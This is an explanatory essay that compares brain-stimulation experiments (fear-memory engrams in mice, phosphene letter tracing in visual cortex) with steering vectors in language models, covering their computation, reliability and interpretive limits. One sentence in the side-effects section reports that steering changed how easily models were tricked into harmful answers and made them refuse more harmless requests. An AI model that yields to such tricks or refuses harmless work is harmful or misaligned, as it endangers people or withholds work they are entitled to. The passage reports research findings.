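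Experimenters had changed a mouse's behaviour with far less knowledge of its circuits 14 years earlier. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, made mice freeze in a harmless box by reactivating neurons that had been active during a frightening event elsewhere. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.)

Their method relied on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on after they have been active. In the engineered mice, c-fos activity led a neuron to produce a light-sensitive channel, unless the mouse was taking the drug doxycycline. The researchers could therefore choose when to tag neurons by stopping the drug. They let the mice get used to box A, stopped the drug for two days and then gave the mice electric shocks in box B. They then put the mice back on the drug, returned them to box A and shone light into the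 dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

The mice froze about 15% of the time while the light was on, and significantly less while it was off. Light had no such effect on mice that had visited box B without getting shocks, or on mice whose tagged neurons produced a fluorescent protein without the light-sensitive channel. It also had no significant effect when the researchers had tagged the neurons in a different, harmless place and given the shocks in box B. So the freezing depended on reactivating neurons that had been active in the place where the shocks happened.

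Liu and colleagues had to know which part of the brain to target. Earlier studies had found that only 2–4% of the main cells in the dentate gyrus are active in a given place, and that different places activate different cells. The researchers also needed a gene that marks active neurons, and had to know when the mouse was learning. But they didn't need to know how the tagged neurons connect or what each one represents. Learning had already activated the relevant neurons, so the researchers could bring back part of the brain's earlier state without decoding it.

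Their control was crude, however. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to the place where they got the shocks, four times as much as they did with the light. This was partly because the researchers had also tagged neurons that happened to be active before the shocks. Stopping the drug for one day instead of two reduced this extra tagging and raised freezing to about 25%. Stimulating both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%.

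The light also set the rhythm of the neurons' firing. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions*, 20 pulses per second work in the dentate gyrus, but four per second work better in the prefrontal cortex and in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. An experimenter who moves to a new region therefore has to learn something about how its neurons respond, if only by trying several pulse rates.

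The method can recover memories that an animal seems to have lost. Mice normally forget what frightened them in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that researchers tagged dentate gyrus neurons in 17-day-old mice during shocks, then reactivated those neurons with light when the mice were 63 days old. The adult mice froze when the light came on, but mice that had received no shocks did not.

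### Tracing letters on visual cortex

Neighbouring points on the surface of visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the scene. An experimenter can use this map to work out which cells to stimulate, and a small electric current makes a person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, at the matching place. The dentate gyrus has no obvious map of this kind.

This suggests that stimulating several electrodes at once, like pixels on a screen, could let blind people see images. In practice, the spots tend to merge or stay isolated, and people don't see a shape. *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020) describes one participant who saw only two large spots when the researchers stimulated five electrodes together. They had more success stimulating the electrodes one after another, much like tracing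 a letter on someone's palm.

The researchers needed to know each person's map only at the few places where there were electrodes. Blind participants drew on a touchscreen where each phosphene appeared. For sighted participants, who had electrodes in place because of epilepsy, the researchers could also find out which part of the scene activated the cortex under each electrode. To produce phosphenes between these known locations, they sent current through two neighbouring electrodes at once. In one blind participant, one electrode alone produced a phosphene 13.3° to the right of where the participant was facing, and the other produced one at 5.4°. With 70% of the usual current through each, the phosphene appeared at 9.8°, roughly halfway between.

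One blind participant named 14 of 15 traced shapes from a set of five, and another named 37 of 40 from a set of four. A sighted participant named 15 of 23, also from a set of four. The second blind participant also told upward lines from downward ones with 87% accuracy at 86 lines per minute. These results are impressive for five or six electrodes, but choosing between a few known shapes is much easier than seeing an unfamiliar scene.

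Here too the activity was unlike anything that occurs naturally. A real letter T mainly activates neurons that prefer vertical or horizontal lines, but a current excites all the neurons near the electrode, whatever they prefer. In an article on Technology Networks, Beauchamp says primary visual cortex has half a billion neurons, of which the electrodes stimulated only a small fraction. Stronger currents don't solve this. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that they sometimes produce a second phosphene, mirrored above or below the first, perhaps because the current spreads into a neighbouring part of the map.

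The map is knowledge of the architecture, and it was enough for the researchers to place spots of light where they wanted them. To reproduce the activity caused by seeing a real letter T, they would also need to know which lines each neuron responds to most strongly and be able to stimulate neurons separately.

### How to compute a steering vector

AI researchers don't have this precision problem, because they can set every number in an activation. They still have to decide what to change. They usually add a steering vector, which is a direction chosen to make some behaviour more likely, to the model's activations.

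Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains a common method with a question about patience: would you prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week? A researcher gives the model the question twice, once followed by the impatient answer and once by the patient one, and records the activation at the answer each time. The steering vector is the average difference over many such pairs:

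steering vector = average of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

In Braun's experiments each activation contained 4,096 numbers, and each vector came from 250 pairs. With two numbers and two pairs, all invented, the calculation looks like this:

| Question | Impatient answer | Patient answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

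The average difference is (2, 1). If the activation for a new question is (1, 2), adding the vector changes it to (3, 3), which should make an impatient answer more likely. Subtracting the vector gives (−1, 1), which should make an impatient answer less likely. Researchers can multiply the vector by a number to make the change larger or smaller.

This calculation requires access to the activations and some contrasting examples, but no understanding of the weights. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the system produces the state itself, and the researcher only has to record it and restore part of it.

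### Reliability and side effects

Steering vectors work on average for many behaviours, but not reliably. Braun discusses a study by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs. Some behaviours were easy to steer, while others hardly changed.

To find out why, Braun tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. In the example above, the differences (2, 2) and (2, 0) are both fairly close to their average, (2, 1). The differences (5, −3) and (−1, 5) have the same average, but neither points in that direction, so adding (2, 1) would poorly reproduce either one. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly describes how the model represents a behaviour. A researcher can check this from the activations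 before steering the model.

Steering can also have unintended effects. Very strong steering makes a model's writing worse, perhaps because it produces activations that the later layers never received in training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for various behaviours changed how often people could trick a model into answering harmful requests, and made models refuse more harmless ones. If a successful intervention must leave other behaviour intact, these are partial failures even when the target behaviour changes as intended.

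The simplest alternative is to tell the model what to do. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to mention programming constructs even when they have nothing to do with the question, then asking it how to make a cake. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompts like this with other methods on two small Gemma models. Prompting controlled the output best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders did worse.

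The same study measured how well each method detected a concept in the activations. Taking the difference between averages, which is how Braun computes a steering vector, was among the best methods. So a direction can work well for detecting a concept but much less well for controlling it, because the later layers may make little use of that direction.

Sparse autoencoders may have done badly in *AxBench* partly because of how the researchers chose features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and name features, and got results close to those of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Labels therefore seem to help researchers find the right features for controlling a model.

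Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason that prompting works better. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength for each token:

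change at a token = overall strength × strength for this token × steering vector

The function calculates the steering strength for each token from that token's own activation. This method outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them.

A simpler improvement is to steer for a shorter time. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, changed the activations only over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this kept much of the control while doing less damage to the models' general abilities, and sometimes a single token was enough. The brief change even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. It can influence the rest of the response because later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones.

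These newer methods have narrowed or closed the gap with prompting in some tests. But prompting remains highly competitive and requires no access to the model's internals. It works because the model has already learned to follow instructions, much as the light worked because the mouse had already learned to fear box B. The person writing the prompt can use this learned structure without understanding it.

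### Why an effect does not reveal a function

An intervention can succeed without such understanding, so its success is weak evidence of how the system works. Neurons pass a disturbance on to other neurons, and the behaviour may depend on what happens several steps away. When Liu and colleagues stimulated neurons in the dentate gyrus, the number of recently active cells also rose in CA3, the next region along. It was about as high as in mice that had returned to the place where they got the shocks.

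The tagged neurons might therefore store the fear themselves, or they might only activate cells elsewhere that store it. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, a review, raises the possibility that they activate neurons in the amygdala that link the place with the shock. Liu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the tagged neurons represent the place and the amygdala connects it with the shock. The freezing alone can't show which explanation is right.

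It also doesn't show that the mouse normally needs those neurons to remember. Liu and colleagues point out that other parts of the hippocampus may be able to trigger the same fear by a different route. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Denny and colleagues later silenced tagged dentate gyrus neurons while mice were recalling a frightening place, and the mice showed less fear. So the neurons do contribute to normal recall, but this result doesn't establish what they contribute.

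A failed intervention can be just as misleading. The same review describes a study by Ramirez and colleagues, who created false memories by reactivating tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1. The negative result could mean that CA1 has a different role in memory, but it could also come from stimulating the neurons in the wrong way, because the usual rate of 20 pulses per second works poorly in CA1.

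Steering vectors raise the same difficulty. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well but pointed in different directions, so even if the model represents the behaviour in a single direction, they cannot all be that direction. Edits made through a natural language autoencoder, such as changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text description of an activation, are also stronger evidence that the activation affects behaviour than that the model normally uses the activation in the way described.

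Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a part performs, then predict where and when an effect will appear and which later signals will change or stay the same. Checking these predictions tests an explanation more strictly than the chip lesions did. For instance, someone who thinks a vector represents impatience could check whether it changes how the model weighs delays without affecting its arithmetic.

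### Finding missing connections by stimulation

Although an effect doesn't reveal a part's function, it can reveal structure that recordings miss. Sourmpis and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose that areas A and B are always either both active or both quiet, and that both are active on 75% of trials. Two different circuits could produce this:

- In the one-way circuit, outside input activates A on 75% of trials, and A always activates B.
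- In the two-way circuit, each area has its own outside input on 50% of trials, independently of the other, and whichever area becomes active activates the other.

In the two-way circuit, both areas stay quiet only if neither receives input, which happens on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of trials. Both are active on the other 75%, as in the one-way circuit. If the researchers can see only whether each area is active, recording more trials would not help them tell the circuits apart. Silencing B would, because A would still be active on 75% of trials in the one-way circuit but on only 50% in the two-way circuit.

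Stimulation can also help researchers estimate the strengths of individual connections, as it did in the worm. Ren, Bok and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks*, studied a problem that is common in larger brains, where many neurons hardly ever fire. They simulated a neuron that received signals from some of the 200 neurons around it. Two thirds of the 200 fired only about once a minute. An algorithm tried to work out the strength of every connection by predicting when the receiving neuron would fire and correcting itself after each mistake:

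change in estimated strength = learning rate × (actual spike − predicted spike) × input

A spike counts as 1 and no spike as 0. If an input neuron is silent, the last term is 0, so the algorithm never corrects its estimate for that neuron. The estimates for active neurons are also less accurate. Without stimulation, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was only 0.44. It rose to 0.97 after 15 rounds in which the researchers made a quarter of the neurons fire rapidly.

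Ren and colleagues had the advantage of knowing how the receiving neuron turns its inputs into spikes, since they had written the rule. The improvement was also less consistent in a more realistic test, which fed recordings from cultured rat neurons into a simulated circuit. Stimulation significantly improved the estimates for three of six groups of connections. Even so, the method shows how experimenters could use interventions to learn some of the structure that recordings alone don't reveal.

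With enough of that knowledge, a researcher could choose interventions far more precisely. Sourmpis and colleagues calculated how a small push to each neuron in a fitted network would change a simulated mouse's jaw movement. The Jacobian lens uses the same kind of calculation on a language model. Stimulating the 20 neurons with the largest positive effects made the jaw move more, and stimulating the 20 with the most negative effects made it move less. They have shown this only with a fitted network standing in for the animal. In a living mouse, the choice of neurons would be only as good as the network's representation of how they influence one another.
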